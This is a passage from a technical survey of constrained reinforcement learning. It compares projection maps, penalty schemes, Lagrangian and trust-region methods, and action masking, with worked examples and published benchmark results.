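a ↦ c + tanh(|a − c| / |b − c|)(b − c)

The hyperbolic tangent approaches 1 without reaching it, so a longer proposal always gives a longer executed action. The radial slope is the change in the executed action's distance from the centre per unit change in the proposal's distance. On the disc, it is 1 at the centre, about 0.24 at (0.3, 0) and 0.02 at (0.6, 0). Kasaura and colleagues note that the gradient never vanishes, but at (1, 0) the slope is only 0.0005. An actor that starts far outside the set may therefore learn hardly any faster than with clipping.

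Squashing also changes actions that are already allowed. The proposal (0.2, 0) is allowed on the disc, but the arm executes (0.160, 0). The actor has to propose (0.323, 0) to get (0.2, 0). This shift does little harm if the agent trains with the map in place, but it would change the behaviour of a policy trained without the map.

Walter and colleagues study a related map from earlier work on action masking, the ray mask. Its linear version executes c + (|a − c|/λ)(b − c), where λ is the distance from c to the edge of the full action range along the same ray. On the disc, with torques between −1 and 1, the slope along the first axis is 0.22 everywhere. However, this version distorts proposals much more, mapping (0.2, 0) to (0.045, 0). Their hyperbolic version is radial squashing rescaled so that a proposal at the edge of the full range maps to the boundary of the allowed set.

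A third design clips first and then pulls the result inwards. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, define

p(a) = c + r(|a − c|²)(q(a) − c)

where q is the clipped action that α-projection would give. The function r starts above 0, increases strictly, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Two proposals on the same ray have the same q but different values of r, so they lead to different actions. Schneider and Kuhn prove that this map matches every point of the unconstrained space with exactly one point in the interior of a convex set, and that its Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, which is almost everywhere. At those points, the gradient with respect to the proposal can be zero only if the gradient with respect to the executed action is zero too.

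The output never reaches the boundary, though, and many constrained problems have their best action there. The proposal would have to grow without limit to approach it. In practice, weight decay or clipping keeps |a − c| below some bound M. If the best action lies on the boundary at distance D ≤ M from the centre, the resulting loss of value is at most

L(1 − r(M²))D

where L limits how fast the value can change with the action. As an illustration, take r(ρ) = (0.5 + ρ)/(1 + ρ), one of many functions that qualify. On the disc, the bound is 0.0011 L for M = 10 but 0.056 L for M = 1, and with M = 1 the arm can use no more than three quarters of the permitted torque.

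An invertible Jacobian can also be very small. With the same r, the slope drops from 0.57 just inside the circle to 0.045 just outside. Schneider and Kuhn acknowledge that no global bound can guarantee a large gradient wherever the loss is far from its optimum. They tested the map on decision-focused learning problems such as choosing a portfolio, so we don't yet know how well it works with a critic that is still learning.

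| Map on the disc | Executed action for (0.2, 0) | Executed action for (0.6, 0) | Radial slope at (0.3, 0) | Radial slope at (0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-projection | (0.2, 0) | (0.224, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Radial squashing | (0.160, 0) | (0.222, 0) | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Linear ray mask | (0.045, 0) | (0.134, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soft-radial projection, with the r above | (0.104, 0) | (0.141, 0) | 0.06 | 0.07 |

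### Which sets have a usable centre

Every ray map assumes that the straight line from c to any feasible action stays inside the feasible set. A set with such a point is called star-shaped. Convex sets are star-shaped with any interior point as c, and so are some non-convex sets, such as an L-shaped corridor with c where its two arms meet. The ring is not star-shaped, because the line from any point on it to the opposite side crosses the hole.

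The allowed set also needs an interior. Three bike allocations that must add up to 90 lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, so the set of such allocations has no interior in that space. Schneider and Kuhn address this by using coordinates within the plane, which describe the bike allocations with two free numbers instead of three.

For a disc or an ellipse, the formula gives the centre directly. For linear limits, Kasaura and colleagues use the Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set. Every actor update needs a centre for each state in the batch, so they store the centres with the agent's past experience and reuse them.

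Limits on states make the centre of the safe set harder to find, because the set has no explicit description. Walter and colleagues compared two approximations. One fits a large zonotope inside the safe set and uses its centre. The other finds the nearest safe action, continues in the same direction to the far side of the set, and takes the midpoint. The midpoint method needs less computation, but it corrects only unsafe actions, so a safe action stays in place while an unsafe one right next to it moves to the midpoint. The zonotope method gave better average returns on a quadrotor task (−251 against −432) and an energy task (−8,793 against −79,594), with no difference on a pendulum task. They conclude that correcting actions smoothly seems to matter more for learning than correcting them rarely.

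ConstraintNet, which Kasaura and colleagues describe but did not test, outputs a weight for each corner of a convex polytope. The agent executes the weighted average of the corners, so the method needs no centre. This works for the square, which requires four weights, but a box of limits on twelve joints would require 4,096.

### What the maps do to a random policy

SAC and similar algorithms need the probability density of the executed action to compute their entropy bonus. For a smooth, invertible map, the density of the mapped action is the density of the original action divided by the absolute value of the map's Jacobian determinant. For radial squashing on the disc, this determinant is about 0.0068 at (0.6, 0), so the density there rises 146-fold.

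If the actor draws each torque from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, radial squashing puts 55% of the executed actions in the outer tenth of the disc's radius, which makes up 19% of its area. α-projection puts 76% exactly on the circle, where no ordinary density exists. Kasaura and colleagues therefore use two densities, one for the interior and one along the boundary. They get the boundary density by adding up the original probability along the part of each ray that lies outside the set. The policy's entropy is then the sum of the two entropies. The weight of the boundary term is arbitrary and depends on the units of the action, and they set it to 1.

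Radial squashing needs no such device, yet in their benchmark it did clearly worse than α-projection with SAC on the disc. They leave the reason to future research. One possible cause is the entropy bonus. Many implementations of SAC adjust the bonus so that the entropy of a two-dimensional policy settles near −2. Even uniformly random torques over the whole disc have an entropy of only −1.85, so that target would keep the policy close to random. With TD3, which has no entropy bonus, the two maps scored about the same.

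### Taking the projection out of the actor's gradient

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, keep closest-point projection but never differentiate it. They build on the Frank-Wolfe method, a procedure from 1956 for maximising a function over a convex set. It finds the point of the set that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient, moves part of the way there, and repeats. Their algorithm, Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization (NFWPO), takes one such step for each state in a batch and then trains the actor to imitate the result:

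1. Project the actor's proposal μ(s) onto the feasible set: x = P_s(μ(s)).
2. Compute the critic's gradient g at x, and find the feasible action v that maximises vᵀg.
3. Form the reference action ã = x + η(v − x), with a step size η between 0 and 1.
4. Take one gradient step on the actor's parameters to reduce the squared error |μ(s) − ã|², summed over the batch.

Both x and v lie in a convex set, so ã does too, and no second projection is needed. The set must also be closed and bounded, or v might not exist.

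Suppose the allowed set is the disc, the actor proposes (0.6, 0), and the critic's gradient is (−1, 0). A projection layer would then pass no gradient back to the actor. In NFWPO, x is (0.2236, 0) and v is the opposite point on the circle, (−0.2236, 0). With η = 0.05, the value Lin and colleagues used for this task, the reference action is (0.201, 0), and the regression pulls the proposal towards it.

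The proposal is 0.399 away from this reference action. The gap between the proposal and the disc accounts for 0.376 of that distance, and the critic for only 0.022. For proposals this far outside the disc, the regression acts mainly as a penalty on distance to the feasible set, much like the loss that Chen and colleagues add to their projection layer. This fits Lin and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on total joint power. NFWPO's proposals broke the limit on 3% of steps, while PPO, TRPO and SAC, with projection added afterwards, proposed infeasible actions on more than 75%.

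Kasaura and colleagues print the reference action as P_s(μ(s) + η(v − x)), whereas the original formula starts from x and has no outer projection. In the example, the printed version moves the proposal from 0.6 to 0.578 and then projects it back to (0.2236, 0), which discards the critic's contribution. If the benchmark code follows the printed version, its NFWPO results are for a somewhat different algorithm.

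Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a simpler version with finitely many states, a separate action stored for each, and exact values. Under smoothness conditions on rewards and transitions, no update makes the policy worse in any state. The quantity gᵀ(v − x), which measures the improvement still available according to the gradient, tends to zero. This guarantees a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. The proof needs a step size that shrinks with that quantity, whereas NFWPO uses a constant η. Since v normally lies on the boundary, NFWPO's steps stay long even close to an optimum in the interior. Around a best torque of (0.1, 0), the reference action moves by 0.006 in one direction or 0.016 in the other, although the actor's low learning rate smooths out much of this movement.

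The NFWPO paper also states that NFWPO reduces to DDPG when there are no constraints. The proof rewrites DDPG as regression onto x + ηg. But without constraints, vᵀg has no maximum, so the equivalence holds only if one replaces v − x with g.

Their experiments covered bike sharing, traffic allocation in a communication network, the two-joint arm with the disc constraint, and HalfCheetah, with five random seeds per task. On a bike-sharing task with five stations, they measured the gradient on both sides of an OptLayer projection. It was never zero at the executed action but mostly close to zero at the proposed action, which confirms that the layer caused the loss of gradient. NFWPO had the highest return on every task. However, because OptLayer was slow, they updated its actor only once every 50 steps. The other methods had this handicap only on the network task.

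### Ray maps in a differentiable simulator

Walter and colleagues compared closest-point projection with ray maps in their differentiable simulators. Their main algorithm, SHAC (Short-Horizon Actor-Critic), follows the reward gradient through the simulator for a short stretch and uses a critic to estimate the reward after that. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, and to run a household's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms comfortable. Each result comes from ten random seeds, with settings tuned for training without a safeguard.

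| Correction during SHAC training | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 (1 run stuck) | −157 | −114,164 (1 run stuck) |
| Closest-point projection | −8 (2 runs stuck) | −333 | −89,167 |
| Linear ray mask | −8 | −251 | −8,793 |

The returns are averaged only over the runs that converged, so the pendulum column leaves out the failed runs. The pendulum's action is a single torque, and projection onto the interval of allowed torques removes the whole gradient for any proposed torque outside that interval. Walter and colleagues attribute the two stuck runs to this. On the quadrotor, the ray mask did better than projection on average, but the confidence intervals overlap.

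The gap on the energy task is far too large to be due to chance, but a fuller gradient may not be the cause. SHAC did badly there even without a safeguard. Walter and colleagues attribute this to noise in the environment and suspect that weaker gradients stabilised the learning. With PPO, which does not differentiate through the correction, the ranking reversed (−339,006 with the ray mask and −2,293 with projection), though three of the projection runs got stuck.

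Walter and colleagues also added a penalty on the distance between proposed and executed actions, which brought projection level with unsafeguarded training. When they replaced the ray mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix, so that the gradient passes through unchanged, two, one and two of ten runs got stuck on the three tasks respectively. Without the penalty, the hyperbolic ray mask learned worse policies than projection on the balancing tasks. They had not expected this and suggest that the gradient along the ray was too small, which agrees with the slope of 0.02 on the disc. With the penalty, the hyperbolic mask gave the best quadrotor results of all the safeguards and converged in every run.

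All of them took a lot of computing time. On the pendulum, SHAC took 5.1 times as long with projection as without a safeguard, and 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. Much of the extra time went into finding the set's centre, which would be unnecessary if the centre were already known.

### Limiting each step of a flow-matching policy

Many recent robot policies generate an action gradually. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise and moves it in small steps, each along a velocity that a neural network predicts, until it becomes a sequence of future actions. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a ray map to each step. It trains the policy on demonstrations rather than rewards, so its results concern the map and not reinforcement learning itself.

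If x is the current point and d = v/N the planned step, ActSafeGuard executes

x_next = x + min(1, α)d

where α is the fraction of d at which the step would hit the nearest limit. This is α-projection with the current point as its centre. On the square, a step of (0.3, 0.1) from (0.1, 0) would cross the limit on the first torque a third of the way along, so the point moves to (0.2, 0.033). If the starting noise is feasible, every later point is too, and the method never has to compute a separate centre.

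The Jacobian of a shortened step has the same form as the one for α-projection, so the network gets a training signal for a step's direction but not its length. Ma and colleagues describe this as sliding along the boundary. If a point already lies on the boundary and the velocity points outwards, α is zero, so the point does not move and the gradient vanishes.

They tested the method in simulation on a two-armed robot with four manipulation tasks, such as lifting a pot and hanging up a mug. They built it into two existing robot models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. For each task they collected 300 demonstrations and set the joint limits to the most extreme values in them, so all the demonstrations obeyed the limits. After training on these demonstrations, π0.5 without a safeguard stayed within the position limits on only 51% of steps, and Fast-WAM on only 23%. With ActSafeGuard both reached 100%, as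 the method's construction guarantees.

Task success did not fall much. For π0.5, it rose from 75% to 80% with position limits and to 82% when speed limits were added. For Fast-WAM, it fell from 83% to 82% in one setting and stayed at about 83% in the other. Each figure comes from 400 episodes, so the gains for π0.5 are borderline statistically significant.

An ablation by Ma and colleagues shows how much the gradient through the correction can matter. They kept the safeguard active but treated its scaling factor as a constant during training. When a shortened step falls short of its target, the network then learns to output a longer step, which has no effect because the safeguard shortens it again. On a shoe-placing task with position and speed limits, success fell from 98% to 3%, although every step stayed within the limits. On a cup-placing task with only position limits, success fell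 from 97% to 95%.

Ma and colleagues also ran two tasks on a physical robot, with five trials each. In one, the arm guided a ball along an L-shaped track. It succeeded five times with ActSafeGuard and four times without, but these are too few trials to tell whether the method helped. Ma and colleagues present the L shape as evidence that the method extends to non-convex sets. Finding where a step meets the boundary is no harder there, but training uses points on the straight line between the starting noise and a demonstrated action. In an L-shaped corridor, that line can cross the forbidden corner even when both ends are feasible.

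## Penalising violations during learning

Closest-point projection keeps executed actions legal, but because of action aliasing it gives the actor little incentive to propose feasible actions. The usual remedy is to penalise the agent for each infeasible proposal. Designers also use penalties alone, without correcting actions before they are executed. The penalty is then the only thing that discourages illegal actions, and its weight must be chosen much more carefully.

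### Where the penalty enters

Markgraf and colleagues compare three ways to feed a violation signal into learning. All three use the squared distance between the proposed action a and its projection P_s(a):

h(s, a) = w‖a − P_s(a)‖²

The weight w determines how much a violation counts relative to the reward. The value of h is zero for a feasible proposal and 0.2w for the proposal (0.6, 0.3) on the disc.

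The simplest option is to subtract h from the reward. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the critic now estimates Q(s, a) − Q_pen(s, a), where

Q_pen(s, a) = E[ Σ_k γ^k h(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) ], starting from s_t = s and a_t = a

This sum includes later penalties, so a feasible action can have a high Q_pen if it leads to states where the policy proposes infeasible ones. Suppose a feasible torque moves the arm to a position from which the next ten proposed actions will each lie 0.5 outside the feasible set. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the Q_pen of that torque is about 2.4.

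A reward penalty can remove the effects of aliasing only if the projection is part of the environment. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic receives only executed actions. It therefore assigns the same value to the proposals (0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0), which are executed as the same action, although their penalties differ. Even with the penalty, the projection's Jacobian removes the outward component of the critic's gradient.

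The second option, the per-sample loss, avoids the critic. It adds w‖μ(s) − P_s(μ(s))‖² to the actor's loss for every state in the batch, as Chen and colleagues did in PROF. The gradient of this term with respect to the proposal a = μ(s) is 2w(a − P_s(a)). At a = (0.6, 0) with w = 1, the gradient is (0.753, 0), so the update reduces the torque on the first joint, along the direction the projection layer blocks. For a stochastic policy, Markgraf and colleagues apply the loss to the mean of the action distribution.

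The per-sample loss measures only the current violation, so it doesn't penalise the torque in the example above, which is itself feasible. Its gradient also shrinks as the proposal approaches the set. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each gradient step on the proposal removes 20% of the remaining distance, so the proposal gets closer to the edge but never crosses it. If the best action lies inside the set, this term alone won't bring the actor there.

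Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a third option, a penalty critic. This is a separate network that learns Q_pen from proposed actions, while the main critic learns the value of executed ones. Its training target is h(s, a) + γQ_pen(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's proposal in the next state. A deterministic actor combines both gradients:

(∂Q/∂a at the executed action × ∂P/∂a − ∂Q_pen/∂a at the proposed action) × ∂μ/∂θ

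The penalty term's gradient doesn't pass through the projection's Jacobian, and like the reward penalty, the term includes later violations. In a single-state illustration, the per-sample loss left the proposed action on the edge of the allowed set, whereas the penalty critic moved it inside. One probable reason is that Q_pen can keep decreasing as the action moves further inside the set, if actions near the edge tend to lead to later corrections. A fitted network is also unlikely to have a slope of exactly zero at the edge.

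### How large the weight has to be

A problem with a single step and a single action component shows what the weight does. Let d be the distance by which the action exceeds its limit, and suppose the reward rises at rate k outside the limit. Without projection and with a squared penalty, the agent maximises

k·d − w·d²

Suppose the reward rises at rate k as an action exceeds its limit by d, and the penalty is wd². The reward minus the penalty is then greatest at d = k/(2w). For k = 1 and w = 2, the best action exceeds the limit by 0.25. Raising w to 20 reduces this to 0.025, but no finite weight reduces it to zero, because just past the limit the squared penalty is almost zero while the reward still rises at rate k.

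Suppose the agent gains k in reward for each unit of distance d it goes past the limit, and a linear penalty subtracts w per unit. The agent then maximises (k − w)d, so it stays within the limit if w exceeds k and goes as far past it as its action range allows if w is smaller than k. The designer therefore has to choose a weight above the largest k in any state, usually without knowing k. If the penalty uses the violation magnitude CV instead of a distance, the threshold also depends on how the constraint is scaled.

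With projection, the executed action stays at the limit however large d, the distance from the proposed action to the allowed set, becomes. Outside the set, only the penalty, −w·d² or −w·d, then varies with d, so any positive weight w makes d = 0 the best choice. The same holds over many steps, because for every deterministic policy there is another that proposes the projected actions directly and earns the same rewards without a penalty. In principle, the penalty therefore changes the agent's proposals without lowering the best return it can achieve.

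This no longer holds for a policy with a fixed amount of randomness, because some of its samples fall outside the limit whenever its mean is close to the limit. Suppose the best action is exactly at the limit, the reward falls by 1 for each unit an action moves inside it, and the policy samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. With projection and no penalty, the return keeps rising as the mean moves outwards, because more samples are projected onto the best action. With a squared penalty, the best mean moves inside the limit once w exceeds about 2.1, and the agent gives up some reward to avoid penalties.

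### What a penalty guarantees without projection

A penalty alone does not guarantee that an agent will stay within its constraints during training, because the agent typically has to violate a constraint to learn that doing so is penalised.

Some guarantees exist for the policy that training should eventually reach. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, study a budget B on an episode's total cost. They add the cost so far to the state, since an agent that has nearly used up its budget should act differently from one that has just started. If an episode exceeds the budget, they subtract w times its total cost from its return.

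Let V_free be the best expected return when the agent ignores the budget, and V_safe the best return of a policy that never exceeds it. The optimal policy under the penalty must do at least as well as the safe policy, so its expected penalty is at most V_free − V_safe. Each episode over budget incurs a penalty of more than wB. Therefore

probability of exceeding the budget ≤ (V_free − V_safe) / (wB)

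If V_free is 100, V_safe is 80 and the budget is 10, a weight w of 40 limits the probability of a violation to 5%, and a weight of 200 limits it to 1%. Jiang and colleagues' theorem rules out violations entirely only if the weight is infinite. The bound is useless when the budget is zero, but they also analyse a variant in which every violating episode incurs the same total penalty, whatever its cost. In this variant, the probability of a violation is at most (V_free − V_safe)/(wT) for episodes of T steps.

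These guarantees apply only to an optimal policy, and nobody can normally confirm that a trained network is optimal. The designer doesn't know V_free or V_safe beforehand, although Jiang and colleagues suggest raising the weight gradually until the policy meets the constraint. Their formula divides each penalty by γ^t so that discounting doesn't shrink the penalties for late violations. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies a penalty at step 1,000 by about 23,000, and a critic network may fit such a wide range of values poorly.

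A large enough penalty can therefore make violations rare in an optimal policy, but it can't prevent them during training or guarantee that training will produce such a policy. If every executed action must be legal, the agent still needs projection or some other correction.

### Reward penalty, per-sample loss and penalty critic compared

Markgraf and colleagues kept projection active in all their tests of the three options and compared how well the agents learned. They used TD3 for deterministic policies and A2C for stochastic ones, and tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They ran training seven times for each configuration and used ten random seeds for evaluation. They tuned the other hyperparameters for agents without a safeguard and left them unchanged.

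The four tasks differ in where the best actions lie. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the agent has to reach a balanced state at the centre of the safe region, so the actions that earn high reward are largely safe too. In the navigation task, at least one obstacle lies between the start and the goal, and the shortest safe path runs close to it. In the energy task, which Walter and colleagues also used, the agent has to balance low electricity costs against comfort.

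The table gives the average returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each remedy.

| Task | Projection in the environment, no penalty | Projection in the environment, reward penalty | Projection in the policy, no remedy | Projection in the policy, per-sample loss | Projection in the policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
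| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies for projection in the policy reduced convergence failures and raised the average return on all four tasks. In significance tests, at least one remedy always matched or outperformed the reward penalty.

Markgraf and colleagues explain the ranking of the two remedies by where the best action lies. When it lies inside the safe set, the penalty critic can move the actor to it, but the per-sample loss moves it only as far as the edge. In the navigation task the best action is usually on the edge, so both remedies can reach it, and the per-sample loss does so more efficiently. The quadrotor results fit this explanation. With a weight of 2, the per-sample loss raised the return from −66.3 to −49.3 but reduced corrections only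 slightly, from 199.7 to 192.5 per episode. The actor's proposals had apparently moved closer to the safe set without entering it. With the penalty critic, corrections fell to 134.9 per episode.

But the evidence for that ranking is thin. On the navigation task, the two remedies differ by 5 points, with standard deviations of 18 and 19. The energy task is also hard to classify, because Markgraf and colleagues count it among the tasks where safety and performance agree, but elsewhere write that this depends on which objective dominates at the time.

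The reward penalty had mixed results with TD3. On the quadrotor, it gave the highest average return of all the methods and reduced corrections from 194 to 46 per episode. On the pendulum and energy tasks, every weight tested gave a lower average return than no penalty. The unpenalised pendulum agent needed only 0.01 corrections per episode, yet a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the energy task, a weight of 1 eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. A deterministic policy can in principle avoid the penalty without losing reward, so the penalty probably lowered returns by making learning harder.

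For A2C, the location of the projection makes no difference, and in theory the penalty critic is equivalent to a reward penalty. The next table again uses the best weight for each remedy.

| Task | A2C, no penalty | A2C, reward penalty | A2C, per-sample loss on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 | −7.1 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 | −58.6 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −24.8 |
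| Energy | −14.1 | −13.4 | see below |

The unpenalised pendulum agent needed 170 corrections per episode. Its action is a single torque, so once the policy's mean is far outside the safe interval, nearly all sampled actions project to the same end of the interval. They then have the same outcome, so A2C has nothing to learn from. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that penalties usually do better than the per-sample loss for A2C, but on the pendulum the per-sample loss did far better and worked with every weight. With the reward penalty, the pendulum return ranged from −24.6 at a weight of 0.5 to −156.4 at a weight of 2. For the energy task, the published per-sample figures for A2C are identical to those for TD3, which looks like a copying error.

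On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. With a reward penalty of weight 1 or 2, the agent needed 100 corrections per episode, up from 57 without a penalty. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor returns to the difficulty of weighing safety against progress and to the strong baseline. They don't explain why penalising corrections increased them.

With TD3, projection in the policy gives higher returns but takes much longer to train, and neither remedy removes this drawback. A reward penalty adds practically no time. On the quadrotor, the penalty critic took nine times as long as the reward penalty and did no better. On the energy task, the penalty critic's return was −12.6, against −16.1 for projection in the environment without a penalty, but training took 12.5 times as long. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster differentiable solvers to narrow the gap in training time.

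### Adjusting the weight during training

When the constraint is a budget on expected total cost, an algorithm can search for the right weight itself. Lagrangian methods do this by maximising

J_r − λ(J_c − B)

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost, and B the budget. The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. After each policy update, the algorithm sets

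λ ← max(0, λ + κ(J_c − B))

with a small step size κ. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Ideally it settles at the rate at which extra cost would buy extra reward, which is k in the one-step example.

In practice, the multiplier λ and the cost tend to oscillate. Suppose the budget is 25, the step size κ is 0.01, and the policy's cost is 45 per episode, so that λ rises by 0.2 per update. As the cost falls towards 25, λ keeps rising, but more slowly. When the cost reaches the budget, λ is at its peak and may be well above the value needed to hold the cost there. The cost therefore keeps falling, perhaps to 10, and λ shrinks until it is too small to keep the policy within budget, and the cycle repeats.

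*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes two earlier ways to damp this cycle. PID Lagrangian methods borrow from control engineering, where a controller reacts to the current error and its rate of change as well as the accumulated error. APPO, which is based on PPO, adds a quadratic term for cost deviations. Jiang and colleagues use a simpler rule in their version of deep Q-learning. They start with a high weight and multiply it by 0.95 whenever recent episodes have all stayed within budget, down to a fixed minimum. This rule can't produce the same cycle, but it also can't raise the weight if violations return.

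A budget of zero creates a different problem. Costs are never negative, so J_c − B can't be negative either, and Wagner and colleagues point out that the multiplier can then only rise. The agent may go on behaving unsafely if the multiplier starts too low, and it stays overcautious if the multiplier starts too high or a bad phase of training pushes it up.

### Smoother penalties near the limit: IP3O

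Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent instability near the limit by starting the penalty before the policy reaches it. Some earlier methods, such as P3O, use a penalty that is zero within the budget and grows linearly beyond it, so its slope jumps at the limit. In Hazra and colleagues' algorithm, IP3O, the penalty is η·CELU(x), where x is the estimated cost minus the budget, η is a fixed weight, and

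CELU(x) = x for x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) for x < 0

When cost is below the budget, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a bonus for lower cost. The slope of CELU is 1 at the budget and shrinks as cost falls further below it. With α = 0.5, the slope is 0.37 at x = −0.5 and 0.02 at x = −2. The agent therefore has some incentive to keep a margin, but little to become extremely cautious.

Hazra and colleagues present a theorem that IP3O has the same solution as the original constrained problem if η is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The one-step example contradicts this. If the reward rises at rate k and η is larger than k, the agent does best where k = η·exp(x/α), which lies α·ln(η/k) inside the limit. With α = 0.5 and η = 2k, the margin is 0.35. The two solutions are the same only if η equals k. The agent stays within the limit but gives up reward that the constraint would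 permit. A second theorem by Hazra and colleagues does allow for some loss of reward in proportion to α.

IP3O was tested on simulated running, navigation and driving tasks, mostly with a cost limit of 25. It had the lowest violations overall in two of the three main benchmark suites and came close to the best method in the third. On two running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations.

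These results don't carry over to a limit of zero. With non-negative costs, x can then fall below zero only through estimation error, so the curved part of the penalty has no effect, leaving a linear penalty like P3O's. To keep IP3O's smooth transition, the designer would have to allow some violations.

### Aiming for zero violations: SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO specifically for a cost limit of zero. It builds on TRPO, which improves the policy in steps, each limited to a trust region of policies similar to the current one. An older method, CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), looks for the highest reward among zero-cost policies in that region. If it finds none, it minimises the cost regardless of reward.

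This can trap CPO in a policy that is safe but achieves little. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent first decides whether to enter a second state, where one action incurs a cost and the other is safe. The best policy always enters and then takes the safe action. But as long as the agent has any chance of taking the costly action, entering raises the expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of entering, even as the agent learns to act safely there. If that probability starts at 0.5, the agent can never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

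SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. The practical version computes one step that is best for reward, Δ_r, and one that is best for cost, Δ_c, and then mixes them:

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

μ is the smallest weight on the cost step that meets the requirement. Suppose Δ_c would lower the cost by 2, Δ_r would raise it by 1, and β is 0.75, the value Wagner and colleagues use in their main tests. The update must then lower the cost by 1.5, so μ is 0.83. This weight on safety is computed from the current gradients, so it can fall as well as rise.

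Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates with β below 1 converge to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. The practical version has only a local guarantee, which assumes exact gradients and sufficiently small steps.

The experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Methods that needed a cost limit used a limit of zero. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the safe reward, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

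| Task | SB-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 81%, 11 | 99%, 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 78%, −0.49 | 77%, −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 89%, −0.19 | 93%, −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 79%, 0.09 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 75%, 0.23 | 82%, −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 60%, 72 | 100%, 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 33%, 1.3 | 99%, −3.8 |

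CPO was safer on the two Goal tasks and on Car Push, but its rewards there were negative. In recordings of Car Goal, it stayed away from the area containing the goal and the hazards. SB-TRPO made progress on every task, although other methods sometimes struck a different balance between reward and safety. On Swimmer Velocity, for example, P3O earned about twice as much safe reward as SB-TRPO, with 88% of episodes free of violations.

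Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the older methods a cost limit of 15, to see whether a looser limit would help them learn. On Swimmer Velocity, the share of CPO's episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%, and its reward rose only from −3.8 to about zero. On the harder navigation tasks, rewards mostly improved, usually with more violations.

Even with a limit of zero, SB-TRPO committed violations during execution in 34% of episodes on Car Goal and 32% on Point Goal. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to the sparse cost signal. In these tasks the agent typically incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it gets no information from a near miss. They assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm, and recommend adding a safeguard when the trained policy is deployed.

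## Sampling only allowed actions

A policy can also satisfy the constraints by sampling actions only from the feasible set C(s). The agent then executes each sampled action without projecting it first, so projection doesn't flatten the gradient. However, the learning algorithm needs the probability of each action under the restricted policy, which is easy to compute for a short list of discrete actions but hard for most continuous action spaces.

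### Masking discrete actions

A policy over discrete actions usually outputs a raw score, or logit, for each action. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Invalid action masking replaces the logit of every forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. Forbidden actions then have practically zero probability, and the probabilities of the allowed actions keep their original proportions to each other.

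Suppose a game character can walk, wait or open a door, there is no door nearby, and the policy samples "walk". To make that action more likely, the learner follows the gradient of its log-probability. For the "walk" logit, the gradient is 1 minus the probability of "walk". For each other logit, it is the negative of that action's probability.

| | Walk | Wait | Open a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
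| Probability with a mask | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Gradient with a mask | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |

The mask therefore removes the door's logit from both sampling and the update. Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the resulting update is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the usual policy gradient theorem applies.

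They also tested a common shortcut that samples actions from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. If walking and waiting both earn a return of 1, the correct gradient averages zero, because neither action is better. The shortcut's gradient averages (0.125, 0.075, −0.2), so it keeps lowering the door's logit even though the character never tried the door.

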